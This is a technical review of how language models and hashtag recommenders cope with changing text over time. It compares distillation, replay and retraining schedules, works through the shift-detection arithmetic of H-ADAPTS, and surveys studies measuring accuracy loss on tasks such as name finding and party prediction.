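- **Similarities to a queue.** This works the same way, except that the program compares the batch with a much larger stored queue of other tweets. The method is called SEED, for self-supervised distillation.

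The similarity methods need some arithmetic. For tweets i and j with vectors h_i and h_j, scaled to length 1, the similarity is

B(i,j) = exp(h_i · h_j / τ) / sum over k of exp(h_i · h_k / τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula favours the closest tweets. For each tweet i, the loss is the negative sum over j of the teacher's B(i,j) times the logarithm of the student's B(i,j). Suppose the teacher compares a tweet about a football match with two others and gives 0.8 to another football tweet and 0.2 to one about an election. A student that gives 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.69, and a student that copies the teacher has 0.50, the lowest possible value. The two similarity methods also train the model to give a tweet nearly the same vector when it processes the tweet twice with different random parts of the network switched off.

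Logit distillation can work against an update. For the sentence "I keep forgetting to bring a ...", a teacher from 2018 would predict "bag". The distillation loss would push the student back towards that word, while the prediction loss on 2020 tweets would push it towards "mask".

### Scores on 2020 tweets

The table gives the scores after the last round of pretraining. For the 2014 column, the team fine-tuned and tested the same final models on 2014 tweets.

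| Pretraining added to RoBERTa | Hashtags 2020 | Emoji 2020 | Hashtags 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.42 ± 0.2 | 24.42 ± 0.2 | 56.65 ± 0.6 |
| 2014 tweets only | 59.59 ± 0.3 | 26.98 ± 0.2 | 61.62 ± 0.3 |
| 2020 tweets only | 59.87 ± 0.6 | 27.19 ± 0.1 | 59.91 ± 0.3 |
| Four years in turn (sequential) | 59.85 ± 0.4 | 27.69 ± 0.1 | 59.00 ± 0.1 |
| In turn, adapters | 59.01 ± 1.0 | 26.80 ± 0.3 | 58.76 ± 0.7 |
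| In turn, replay | 59.56 ± 1.7 | 27.75 ± 0.1 | 59.00 ± 0.1 |
| In turn, logit distillation | 60.52 ± 0.2 | 27.80 ± 0.1 | 60.93 ± 0.5 |
| In turn, representation distillation | 59.80 ± 0.2 | 27.27 ± 0.2 | 60.47 ± 0.1 |
| In turn, batch similarities | 59.54 ± 0.3 | 27.72 ± 0.3 | 60.72 ± 0.6 |
| In turn, SEED | 59.71 ± 0.2 | 27.66 ± 0.1 | 58.82 ± 0.4 |
| In turn, SEED and logits together | 60.74 ± 0.6 | 27.84 ± 0.2 | 61.28 ± 0.2 |
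| All four years at once, shuffled | 59.95 ± 0.3 | 27.47 ± 0.0 | 60.51 ± 0.3 |

Any extra pretraining on tweets raised the 2020 hashtag score by about three points, but the methods differed much less from one another. Sequential training on four years did no better than training on 2020 alone (59.85 against 59.87), and mixing all the years added only 0.1. Logit distillation added 0.67 points to sequential training, and the best combination added 0.89. On emoji prediction, the same two methods added 0.11 and 0.15, which is about the size of the margins of error.

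The advantage of distillation also differs between the earlier draft and the final version of the paper by Jin and colleagues. In the draft, they used a form of logit distillation whose teacher was always the 2014 model. It scored 59.77 on 2020 hashtags, and they concluded that updating the model year after year did not help on the newest tweets. In the final version, the teacher is the previous year's model, and they conclude that distillation does help. Because the gain changes with the choice of teacher, it is not reliable.

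Training on later tweets caused some forgetting. Pretraining on 2014 tweets raised RoBERTa's score on 2014 hashtags by about 5 points, but only 2.4 of those points remained after sequential training on tweets from three later years. The best distilled model kept 4.6. On a stream like this one, though, distillation mostly preserves the ability to predict old hashtags, which few users need.

Repeated updating can slightly hurt performance. In *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the quarterly Twitter models that Loureiro and colleagues had trained sequentially. After eleven updates, average macro-F1 on seven tweet classification tasks had fallen about one point from 64.30, and the score on the hate speech task had fallen 4.7 points. They estimate that the updates produced about 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving a car for 745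 kilometres. However, the seven tasks use tweets from before the first update, so the newer text had little chance to help. On 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, which fall within the update period, the model updated through the end of 2020 did worst. This was one small test, and the team warns that other data could give different results.

### What distillation costs

Pretraining normally takes two passes through the model per batch, one forward to make predictions and one backward to compute how the weights should change. Replay at every tenth batch raises the average to 2.2 passes. Logit distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, for a total of 3.3 including replayed examples. The combined method takes 5.5 because its similarity training also processes every batch a second time.

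The team measured training times of about 11 hours for sequential training, 19 hours for logit distillation and 27 hours for the combined method. The combined method took about 2.4 times as long as sequential training to gain 0.89 points on hashtags.

More computation does not necessarily produce the same gain. On the research papers, the team gave sequential training 20 percent more steps, but the model did no better on the newest field and slightly worse on tasks from some earlier ones. They also reduced the computation distillation needed by applying it to only one new batch in ten, and it then no longer beat replay on the tasks. They did not run these comparisons on tweets, so it is unknown whether the gains of 0.67 or 0.89 points would remain if every method used the same amount of computation.

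### Where distillation reduces forgetting and where it slows learning

The research papers are a harder test of forgetting because they come from different fields: biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order. In the earlier draft, which stops after materials science, Jin and colleagues list each model's log perplexity after every round. Right after training on computer science papers, the sequential model scored 1.604 on that field and the model with logit distillation scored 1.666, a perplexity about 6 percent higher. After the next round, on materials science, their computer science scores worsened to 1.853 and 1.707, so perplexity rose 28 percent for the sequential model and 4 percent for the distilled one.

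Distillation thus made the model learn a new field slightly less well but retain it much better. When the team repeated the experiment with the larger RoBERTa, some models with replay or distillation again scored lower on a field right after learning it. This trade-off matters less on tweets, because consecutive years of tweets are so similar. By the team's measure, word frequencies differed about a thousandth as much between years of tweets as between fields of research. But this measure mostly reflects common words and hardly reflects hashtags, which change much faster.

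The same similarity between old and new text helps much larger models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six models with 1 to 8 billion weights and continued their pretraining on educational web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original models' scores, and five of the six models also got better at questions about news from before their cutoff. The team's explanation is that the crawls repeat many pages from earlier ones. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses were new, so the data amounted to unplanned replay.

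Averages like these can hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about older news, one of the models, OLMo2-7B, went from right to wrong on 9.3 percent of all the questions after the update, and from wrong to right on 26 percent. Some of those changes must be guesses, since a true-or-false question has only two answers. Jin and colleagues report only average scores, so a stable score in their tables could hide similar changes.

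Jin and colleagues found that replay brings little benefit, whereas *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes replay as widely used in continual pretraining and often effective. The small memory is the likely reason for the difference. On the research papers, one replayed batch in ten adds up to about 800,000 examples per field, drawn from a memory of 100,000, so the model trained on each stored example about eight times and each new one at most once. They suspect that the model overfitted, memorizing the stored examples instead of learning from them. When they replayed twice as often, the log perplexity on biomedical papers rose from 1.737 to 1.913, which fits that explanation. Replay at web scale draws on far larger stores of old text.

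Newer distillation methods use a different teacher. In context distillation, the teacher is the same model with a document in its prompt, so it has access to new facts that a copy from last year lacks. The student learns to answer as the teacher does, but without the document. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares such a method with fine-tuning for three models and two subject areas. Fine-tuning caused significant forgetting, and the new method learned more relative to how much it forgot. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares fine-tuning and several kinds of distillation on the same facts, learned one after another. On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text it generates, retained more in the main comparison. Using varied examples for the later facts also preserved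 much more of the earlier ones.

### Old tweets with new labels

Comparing the model pretrained only on 2014 tweets with the one pretrained only on 2020 tweets isolates the effect of the pretraining text's age. Both models started from RoBERTa and learned the hashtag task from 2020 labels. The 2014 model scored 59.59 and the 2020 model scored 59.87, a difference of 0.28 points that is smaller than the margins. Pretraining on the 2020 tweets raised the score by 3.45 points, and pretraining on the 2014 tweets gave about 92 percent of that gain.

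Amba Hombaiah and colleagues at Google found a much larger loss than Jin and colleagues did, about a quarter of micro-F1, when the tweets were only one year old. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting models, because Jin and colleagues' RoBERTa had read web text up to 2019 and the Google team's BERT had not. The Google team also trained on about 666 million tweets, counting repeats, which is at least 40 times as many as Jin and colleagues used for a year. So much training on one year could tie a model more closely to it. If the Google team's tiny learning rate was not a misprint, their models could also hardly catch up by training on current labels, as Jin and colleagues' models evidently did.

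The age of the pretraining text can hurt performance even here. On 2014 hashtags, the model pretrained on 2014 tweets beat the one pretrained on 2020 tweets by 1.7 points, well outside the margins of error.

The sequential model of Jin and colleagues scored 44.00 on 2020 hashtags when trained on labels from 2014, compared with 59.85 when trained on labels from 2020. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that old labels lowered the score by about 16 points, more than 50 times the drop from old pretraining text.

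That figure is uncertain because of how the team built the label sets. Each year has its own list of the 200 most frequent hashtags, so a classifier trained on the 2014 list cannot rank a hashtag that appeared later, such as one about Covid-19. If half of the 2020 hashtags were missing from the 2014 list, even a perfect classifier would score only about 50. The team may instead have limited these tests to hashtags on both lists, but then the 44 and the 60 come from different test sets. They don't state in the appendix which approach they took.

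Their other results suggest that the test sets differ. The team repeated the experiment on tweets from four half-years in 2019 and 2020, using BERT, whose Wikipedia text ends before 2019. After sequential training, the model scored 48.60 on tweets from the first half of 2020 with labels from the first half of 2019, but only 46.49 with labels from the same period as the test tweets. Year-old labels should not beat current ones during the first months of a pandemic. In the main experiment, labels from 2016 also gave better results than labels from 2018 (see the next table). It is unclear how much of the 16 points comes from missing or different hashtags and how much from changes in how people use them.

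Comparisons between models with the same old labels avoid this problem. The scores below are for 2020 tweets.

| Pretraining added to RoBERTa | 2014 labels | 2016 labels | 2018 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.31 | 42.23 | 37.19 |
| 2014 tweets only | 44.34 | 49.26 | 45.09 |
| 2020 tweets only | 43.44 | 49.41 | 44.34 |
| 2020 tweets only, four times as many steps | 44.34 | 51.78 | 44.69 |
| Four years in turn (sequential) | 44.00 | 49.87 | 46.63 |
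| In turn, batch similarities | 45.22 | 52.14 | 47.47 |
| In turn, SEED and logits together | 45.35 | 51.56 | 47.74 |

Pretraining on tweets again helped by 5 to 8 points, but current tweets helped no more than tweets from 2014. Distillation added one or two points to sequential training. With two of the three sets of labels, training on the 2020 tweets for four times as long did as well as sequential training, so some of the benefit of sequential training may come from the extra training.

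Studies with fixed labels have found similar results. Luu and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining on text from the target period helps only a little compared with fine-tuning on labels from that period. Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested ten models, from RoBERTa to Twitter models trained on text up to 2022, and measured how much each improved when some of its labelled examples came from the test period. In recognizing names in tweets, models already trained on text from that period improved by 3.5 percent and the others by 3.8 percent, so new unlabelled text had not reduced the need for new labels.

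New hashtag labels take almost no effort to obtain, so a system can collect recent posts and fine-tune on them as often as the hashtags change. It also has to add the new hashtags to its list of possible answers.

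## Updating a hashtag recommender when trends shift

Operators of a hashtag recommender can easily collect newly labelled posts, but they still have to decide when to retrain it and on which posts. *Dynamic Hashtag Recommendation in Social Media with Trend Shift Detection and Adaptation* (Cantini, Marozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes H-ADAPTS, a system that checks the most popular hashtags once a day and retrains only when they have changed a great deal. H-ADAPTS extends HASHET, which Cantini, Marozzo and colleagues introduced in *Learning sentence-to-hashtags semantic mapping for hashtag recommendation on microblogs*.

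### From a post to its nearest hashtags

The classifier of Jin and colleagues ranks a fixed list of 200 hashtags. H-ADAPTS instead gives each hashtag a vector and recommends the hashtags whose vectors lie closest to the post. It has three parts:

- **Hashtag space.** Word2Vec, an older and very fast method, learns a vector for every word and hashtag from the words that surround it. Hashtags that people use in similar posts, such as "#stayhome" and "#staysafe", get similar vectors.
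- **Encoder.** DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that trains in about 60 percent less time, reads the post and produces a vector for each word. The average of these vectors represents the post.
- **Mapper.** A small neural network translates the post's vector into the hashtag space.

The training target for each post is the average of its hashtags' vectors. The loss is the cosine distance between this target and the mapper's output, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The system recommends the k hashtags whose vectors are closest in direction to the mapper's output.

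With this design, a new hashtag needs only a vector, whereas a classifier would need a new answer category. One weakness is that the target for a post with several hashtags is the average of their vectors. If a post carries both "#covid19" and "#bts" (a Korean pop group), the target lies between the two, and the nearest hashtag may be neither.

### Detecting a shift

H-ADAPTS counts hashtags as posts arrive and, at the end of each day, compares the ten most frequent with a stored list from the model's last training. The system needs only these counts, whereas the alarm that Amba Hombaiah and colleagues proposed depends on the model's loss.

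The comparison uses the Ranked Jaccard Distance. Cantini and colleagues take the ordinary Jaccard distance, which Amba Hombaiah and colleagues used for vocabulary shift, and replace its counts of units with ranks. On a list of n hashtags, the first has rank n, the last has rank 1, and a missing hashtag has rank 0.

distance = 1 − (sum of the lower of the two ranks, over shared hashtags) / (sum of the average of the two ranks, over all hashtags)

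Suppose the stored list is a, b, c and today's list is b, d, a, with ranks running from 3 for the first hashtag to 1 for the last. Hashtag a has ranks 3 and 1, and b has ranks 2 and 3, so their lower ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. Counting a missing hashtag as 0, the average ranks are 2 for a, 2.5 for b, 0.5 for c and 1 for d, which add up to 6. The distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

For any two lists of n hashtags, the denominator is n(n+1)/2, because the ranks on each list add up to that number and the denominator takes half of each total. For ten hashtags it is 55. Cantini and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, so the system retrains only if the ranked overlap is at most 5.5 out of 55, which means 5 or less because ranks are whole numbers.

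This threshold is very high. A single hashtag in the top five of both lists is enough to prevent an update, whatever happens to the other nine, because its rank is at least 6 on each list. If three new hashtags took the first three places and pushed the others down three places, the overlap would be 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 and the distance only 0.49.

The system also cannot detect when a hashtag keeps its place but changes meaning, as "#usa" did between the 2014 World Cup and the politics of 2017. The change in meaning would not trigger an update, though the next update would correct the hashtag's vector.

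### What an update retrains

When the distance reaches the threshold, H-ADAPTS trains a new version in the background while the old one keeps answering users:

1. It trains Word2Vec on the posts of the last 14 days, which gives new hashtags their first vectors and moves old ones to fit their current use.
2. It resets the mapper to random weights and trains it on the same 14 days, with the encoder frozen.
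3. It unfreezes the encoder and trains the encoder and mapper together on the last 4 days, at a low learning rate.
4. It stores today's ten hashtags as the new list for comparison.

The mapper has to be retrained from scratch because each newly trained Word2Vec space has its own arbitrary layout, so the old mapper would point to the wrong places. The encoder keeps its weights between updates and, since the method uses no replay, is the only part that carries over anything from before the last 14 days. A hashtag that nobody used in those 14 days loses its vector, and the system cannot recommend it until an update after people start using it again.

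### The Covid-19 test

Cantini and colleagues tested the system on 685,284 tweets about Covid-19 from August and September 2020. They trained the first version on tweets from 1 to 14 August and tested it on the rest in date order, measuring recall at k.

They compared four ways of updating the encoder and mapper after a shift. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Update | Average recall | Seconds per epoch | Energy (kWh) |
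|---|---|---|---|
| New mapper on 14 days, then whole model on 14 days | 0.90 | 731 | 0.140 |
| New mapper on 14 days, then whole model on 4 days (H-ADAPTS) | 0.90 | 388 | 0.073 |
| Whole model on 4 days, old mapper as the start | 0.84 | 145 | 0.027 |
| Old mapper only, on 4 days | 0.80 | 72 | 0.013 |

Using 4 days of data instead of 14 in the last step nearly halved the time without lowering recall. However, the 14-day version also reset the encoder to its original public weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer days. Two other updates saved much more time but lowered recall by 6 and 10 points.

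The losses after a shift were probably larger than that, because the recall figures are averages over all weeks, and all four versions were the same model until the first shift, almost four weeks into the test. If the average includes those weeks, the later gaps would be about twice as large.

### Four shifts in two months of tweets

The second test used 523,149 tweets about the US presidential election from September and October 2020. The first two weeks again served as training data. The system detected two shifts in each test.

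| Test | Date in 2020 | Subject | Hashtag on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 10 September | A recording in which Donald Trump admitted playing down the virus | #covid19 (1st, then 4th) |
| Covid-19 | 24 September | A United Nations event on the pandemic, with a video message from BTS | #covid19 (4th, then 1st) |
| Election | 30 September | The first presidential debate | #trump (2nd, then 4th) |
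| Election | 4 October | Trump's positive Covid-19 test | #trump (4th, then 2nd) |

The system reacted one or two days after each event. The *Washington Post* released the recording on 9 September, the debate took place on 29 September, and Trump announced the test result on 2 October.

However, the published lists do not fit the published threshold. In all four cases the two lists share one hashtag, and the lower of its two ranks is 7. The distance is then 1 − 7/55 = 0.87, which is below the threshold, so no update should have followed. The lists may not be in order of frequency, or the program may average a hashtag's rank only over the lists that contain it. With that averaging, the denominator would be about 102 and the distance 0.93, which is above the threshold. Anyone who reuses the method should check the code for this, because a single shared hashtag could then hardly ever prevent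 an update.

The second Covid-19 shift was partly a return to earlier hashtags. Five of the ten hashtags on 24 September, including "#wearamask" and "#pandemic", had been on the August list, and the distance between the two lists is only 0.35. After an update, the stored list comes from a single day, so a brief burst of attention can cause one update when it begins and another when it fades.

### Rivals that stood still

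Cantini and colleagues compared H-ADAPTS with seven models trained once on the first two weeks, including a fine-tuned BERT classifier and HASHET. H-ADAPTS kept a stable weekly recall in both tests, while the other models' recall declined after the first shift. HASHET declined less than the rest but fell further behind H-ADAPTS over time. HASHET is the most useful comparison because it is the same model without updates, so the gap between the two measures the gain from updating.

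The other six provide little evidence about whether H-ADAPTS is a better design. A classifier trained in early August cannot recommend "#trumpknew" in September, and retraining it would have fixed this. Cantini and colleagues decided against periodic retraining because the interval would need tuning, and a fixed interval could waste updates or miss important changes. But H-ADAPTS also has settings to tune, including the threshold, the length of the list and the windows.

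The evaluation doesn't include the same model retrained on a fixed schedule. Weekly retraining would have updated the model about six times in the Covid-19 test instead of twice. At 388 seconds an epoch, ten epochs would take just over an hour on the team's eight-GPU machine, so even daily retraining seems practical for a stream of about 11,000 posts a day. The trigger would save more computing time on a much larger stream or with a larger model.

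The team selected tweets by keywords such as "COVID", "pandemic", "Trump" and "Biden", which also limits what the results show. The hashtag "#covid19" would normally be enough for a tweet to pass the first filter, so a model could score well by recommending "#covid19" for almost everything. This may explain part of the 0.90. On an unfiltered stream, the top ten would mix sport, television and politics and could change almost completely from day to day, while a shift within one subject might never affect it. The threshold would need tuning again.

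### Language models that write hashtags

A large language model can write a hashtag as ordinary text, so it doesn't need a fixed list of hashtags or a vector for each one. It still has to predict which of several good hashtags people use. *A Comprehensive Review on Hashtag Recommendation* (Bansal, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 1,200 variants of "#COVID19". The review covers nearly 150 studies since 2015 and lists only three under methods based on large language models.

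Fan, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *RIGHT*, supply the model with hashtags from similar posts. A search step finds the ten tweets most like the new one and collects their hashtags. A second step scores each hashtag:

score = (average similarity of its tweets to the new tweet + similarity of the hashtag itself) × (1 + (f − 1)/10)

Here f is the number of retrieved tweets that carry the hashtag. A hashtag that appears in three of them, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, scores 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, which is higher than the 1.2 for a hashtag that appears once with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5. The language model then receives the tweet and the highest-scoring hashtags. For a tweet about Windows Virtual Desktop, a model without retrieval wrote out the full name, while the model with retrieval gave "wvd", the commonly used tag.

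On English tweets, retrieval raised the F1 of ChatGPT's first hashtag from 9.72 to 22.39, and on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo from 7.9 to 26.15. Some of this gain may come from the prompt, since only the retrieval prompt included an instruction about capital letters. The ChatGPT model tested was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A small model fine-tuned on the same kind of tweets scored 29.75 without retrieval and 30.58 with it, which suggests that knowing the users' habits mattered more than general ability.

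Retrieval suits changing hashtags because the operator can add new posts to the collection without training anything. Fan and colleagues make this point about training, but they used the training set as their collection and did not test one that was older or newer than the posts. *Retrieval Augmented Encoder-Decoder with Diffusion for Sequential Hashtag Recommendation in Disaster Events* (Bansal, Parimala and Kumar, 2025) applies the same three stages to tweets about disasters, where fixed lists fail quickly. Its last stage is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into hashtags step by step.

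Huawei runs a system that keeps its collection of tags current. *LLM4Tag* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system tags news, advertisements and search queries for hundreds of millions of users. The tags come from the company's own collection, which has more than 100,000 entries for news. For each item, the system first picks about 20 candidate tags. The language model then chooses among them, using up to three similar items that already have tags and up to three passages from web search or a company knowledge base. Finally, a model judges whether each chosen tag fits, and the system drops tags with a confidence below 0.5. Huawei fine-tunes the model every two weeks on about 10,000 labelled examples and updates the store of examples in real time.

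On news, the first hashtag from Tang and colleagues' recommender was right for 90.4 percent of items, against 86.0 percent for the best rival, a fine-tuned model without the retrieval steps. Removing the fine-tuning hurt performance more than removing the retrieved examples and passages. However, the test items were drawn at random from the logs, and most news on a given day concerns people and subjects the model already knows. Retrieval could help much more with a story that broke that morning than it did on average in this test.

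### Unseen hashtags and later hashtags

Standard tests can hide how hard it is to predict new hashtags. *Boosting Multi-modal Keyphrase Prediction with Dynamic Chain-of-Thought in Vision-Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, studies models that read a post's text and image. In the public benchmark, 97 percent of the distinct hashtags in the test set also occur in the training set, compared with only 45 percent in data from real platforms. When the team rearranged the benchmark to match the 45 percent, the F1 score of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights fell from 60.83 to 30.49. The model scored 58.45 on hashtags it had trained on and 7.90 on the others, slightly less than the 8.38 it scored on the others before fine-tuning.

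Fine-tuning helped more on the platform data, where it raised the score on unseen hashtags from 9.94 to 24.98. The team then taught the model to reason before answering. When the loss on a training example was already low, the program replaced the plain hashtags in the target with a version that included reasoning written by a stronger model. This raised the score on unseen hashtags to 12 or 13 on the rearranged benchmark (two of the paper's tables differ) and to 26.43 on the platform data. Reasoning on every post had a drawback, because the model would write a sensible "indiana weather" where users write "in wx".

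Many unseen hashtags are old but rare, and the model may know them from pretraining. It can't have learned a hashtag coined after its knowledge cutoff, so a test on unseen hashtags probably understates how hard new ones are to predict.

Some systems are tested in live trials, which use new posts. *TagLLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates descriptive tags for posts on Dewu, a Chinese shopping platform, and feeds them to the program that decides which posts users see. In the trial, users spent 0.31 percent more time viewing posts, and the click rate on posts in the cold-start setting, where the platform has little user behaviour to go on, rose by 32.37 percent. These figures compare the platform with and without the tags, so they don't show whether the tags get worse as the model ages. Testing that would require comparing an old and a recent version of the model on the same posts.

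Among these studies of language models, only one splits its data by date, and it predicts how popular a hashtag will be instead of recommending one. In *Forecasting the Buzz*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,532 hashtags that trended on Weibo between September and November 2024, trained on the first 80 percent and tested on the last 20 percent. When asked directly for view counts, GPT-4o ranked the hashtags almost at random, with a rank correlation of 0.079, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A conventional statistical model reached 0.332, and 0.387 when also given written reasoning from o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The study tested only on hashtags that came directly after the training ones, so the scores don't show how fast such a model goes out of date.

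In their data, the hashtags received 99.5 percent of views within 23.2 hours of posting, which leaves a recommender little time. A system that compares lists once a day, as H-ADAPTS does, would often find such a hashtag after most people had stopped looking at it. A store that takes in posts as they arrive, like Huawei's, could supply the hashtag much sooner.

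## Which other tasks lose accuracy with time and which do not

Hashtag prediction is an extreme case because the possible answers change along with the language. In many other tasks the possible answers stay the same. For example, a review is positive or negative, and a name in a tweet belongs to a person, a place or an organisation. Between 2021 and 2024, several teams measured how much accuracy models lose on such tasks over time, mostly using small models like BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The losses ranged from nothing to 30 points or more, depending more on the task than on the number of years.

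### Getting worse and falling behind

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) separates two questions that earlier studies often treated as one. The first is whether a fixed model scores lower on later text, which the paper calls deterioration. The second is whether training on newer examples raises scores on a fixed test set, which it calls adaptation. In a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test period, deterioration appears along a row and adaptation down a column. A model that has not deteriorated can still score lower than one trained on newer examples.

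They chose four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences, telling positive from negative Amazon reviews, and assigning *New York Times* articles to sections such as sports or business. They cut each collection into periods of equal size and trained a separate model on each period alone, so every model for a task had the same amount of training data. They tested each model on every later period and averaged three runs. All scores below are F1 for RoBERTa.

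| Task and years | Oldest labels, tested on the next period | Oldest labels, tested on the last period | Newest labels, tested on the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper sections, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The 2019 tweets were easier than those from 2018, since every RoBERTa model, whatever its training year, scored about ten points higher on them. So although the model trained on names in 2014 did ten points better on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2015, it may still have deteriorated. The last two columns are a safer guide because they share a test set. In those columns, newer labels added 2 points for names, 5 for reviews and 8 for newspaper sections.

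RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps all the test periods, so these results are for a fairly current model trained on older labels. Pretraining also helps a model keep its accuracy over time. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a small network with no pretraining on the 2014 tweets, its score for names fell from 21.8 on the 2015 tweets to 10.1 on the 2019 tweets.

A better pretrained model can improve scores more than newer labels do. At finding names in text from 2019, a model using GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors released in 2014, scored 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018. RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the 2014 labels. At predicting an article's newspaper section, RoBERTa with old labels and GloVe with new labels both scored about 78.

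### How fast eight tasks lose accuracy

Luu and colleagues put a rate on the loss. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks from social media, science, news and restaurant reviews, with training sets of roughly equal size for each period, and averaged five runs. For each test period they took the model trained on that same period as the reference and computed

D = −(score of the other model − score of the reference) × sign(training period − test period)

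The sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. When both older and newer training data hurt accuracy, D therefore rises as the training data get newer, and the slope of the best-fit line is the loss per time step. For example, if models trained on 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 70, 75, 80 and 76 on a 2018 test, the values of D are −10, −5, 0 and 4, and the slope is 4.7 points per year.

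| Task | Points lost per time step |
|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Which of three publishers ran a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarizing a news article | 1.38 |
| How a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The summarization score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence a summary shares with a reference, and the other scores are macro-F1. Luu and colleagues describe the time step as a year in one place and as a period (two years for news) in another, so the rates are only roughly comparable across subjects.

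The two Twitter tasks lose accuracy at very different speeds, even though they draw on the same platform. Part of the loss on party prediction comes from the reversal in the ratio of Republican to Democratic tweets. Changes in label ratios cannot explain all of the loss on tasks of this kind, because the publisher task lost 5.46 points even though the team had balanced the three publishers in every period.

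### Five tasks on Twitter

Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared two training sets of the same size. One contained only tweets from before the test period. To make the other, they split the test tweets into four parts, added three to the pool of training examples, drew a sample from the pool and tested on the fourth part. They ran ten models on each task. The loss is the average number of points by which models scored lower with the older training set.

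| Task | Training tweets | Test tweets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | September 2013 to 3 March 2015 | 4 to 14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Deciding whether a name has a given meaning | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Assigning topics | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
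| Positive or negative sentiment | February 2014 to December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 |

Hate speech detection lost the most accuracy despite having almost no time gap, while the task with the longest gap lost none. Many of the hate speech tweets are about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest, and the test covers eleven days of March 2015. A model trained on tweets from some of those days learns which contestants people were abusing that week. The loss therefore overstates what a yearly update would recover, since that model's advantage may come from tweets about the same episode.

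Some of the gain from current examples came from a change in the share of hateful tweets. When both training sets had the same share, the relative gain fell from 5.2 to 3.1 percent, and it disappeared for two of the ten models.

### Why newer text rarely replaces newer labels

Language models get worse at predicting tweets written after their training data ends. The model that Loureiro and colleagues updated through the first quarter of 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity 13.7 percent higher on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from that quarter. For the missing word in a tweet about looking forward to watching "... Game tonight", only the model updated through the last quarter of 2021, after the Korean series *Squid Game* had come out, ranked "Squid" first.

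Knowledge gained from recent text often does not make a classifier more accurate. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Paul Röttger and Janet Pierrehumbert isolated the effect of the text's date more strictly than the other teams did. They made 36 versions of BERT, each pretrained further on a million Reddit news comments from one month between March 2017 and February 2020. Their control model was pretrained further on a million comments from the same forums, spread evenly over all 36 months. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 labelled comments to identify which of five political forums a comment came from.

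With labels from the test month, the control scored a macro-F1 of 46.02 and the model pretrained on current text scored 46.12. With labels spread over all months, the control scored 43.84. Current labels improved the score by about two points, compared with a tenth of a point for current pretraining text.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert traced the reason to individual words. Proper nouns made up under 5 percent of the hidden words but accounted for 37 percent of the overall improvement in prediction. The word fragment at the end of "Kavanaugh", for example, appeared in 107 of 5,000 test comments from September 2018, when the Senate was considering Brett Kavanaugh for the Supreme Court, and in at most nine in any month after December. All five forums discussed him, so the name did not help identify the forum. Of the fragments whose prediction improved most, 66 percent appeared in more than one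 forum, and the rest appeared in 1.3 comments on average.

They expect current text to help more when an event concerns only one of the classes. For example, regional news would help a classifier tell regional news sites apart. They also expect it to help more over decades, when the language itself changes.

Luu and colleagues tested longer gaps and found the same pattern. They pretrained GPT-2 further on either the oldest or the newest text and fine-tuned it on the oldest labels. The scores below are for the newest test data.

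| Task | Old labels | Old labels, old text added | Old labels, new text added | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, tested on 2020 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of a scientific term, tested on 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

Scientific text raised the second score by more than nine points, but papers from before 2000 raised it almost as much as new ones, so most of the gain came from the scientific content. In party prediction, the newest tweets recovered 2.4 points of the 29.6-point gap between old and new labels.

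Ushio and Camacho-Collados's tests support this on tasks other than finding names. Models trained on text from the test period still gained at least as much from current labels as models without such training. The gains were 2.1 percent versus 1.9 percent in deciding what a name means, and 2.0 percent versus 0.6 percent in assigning topics.

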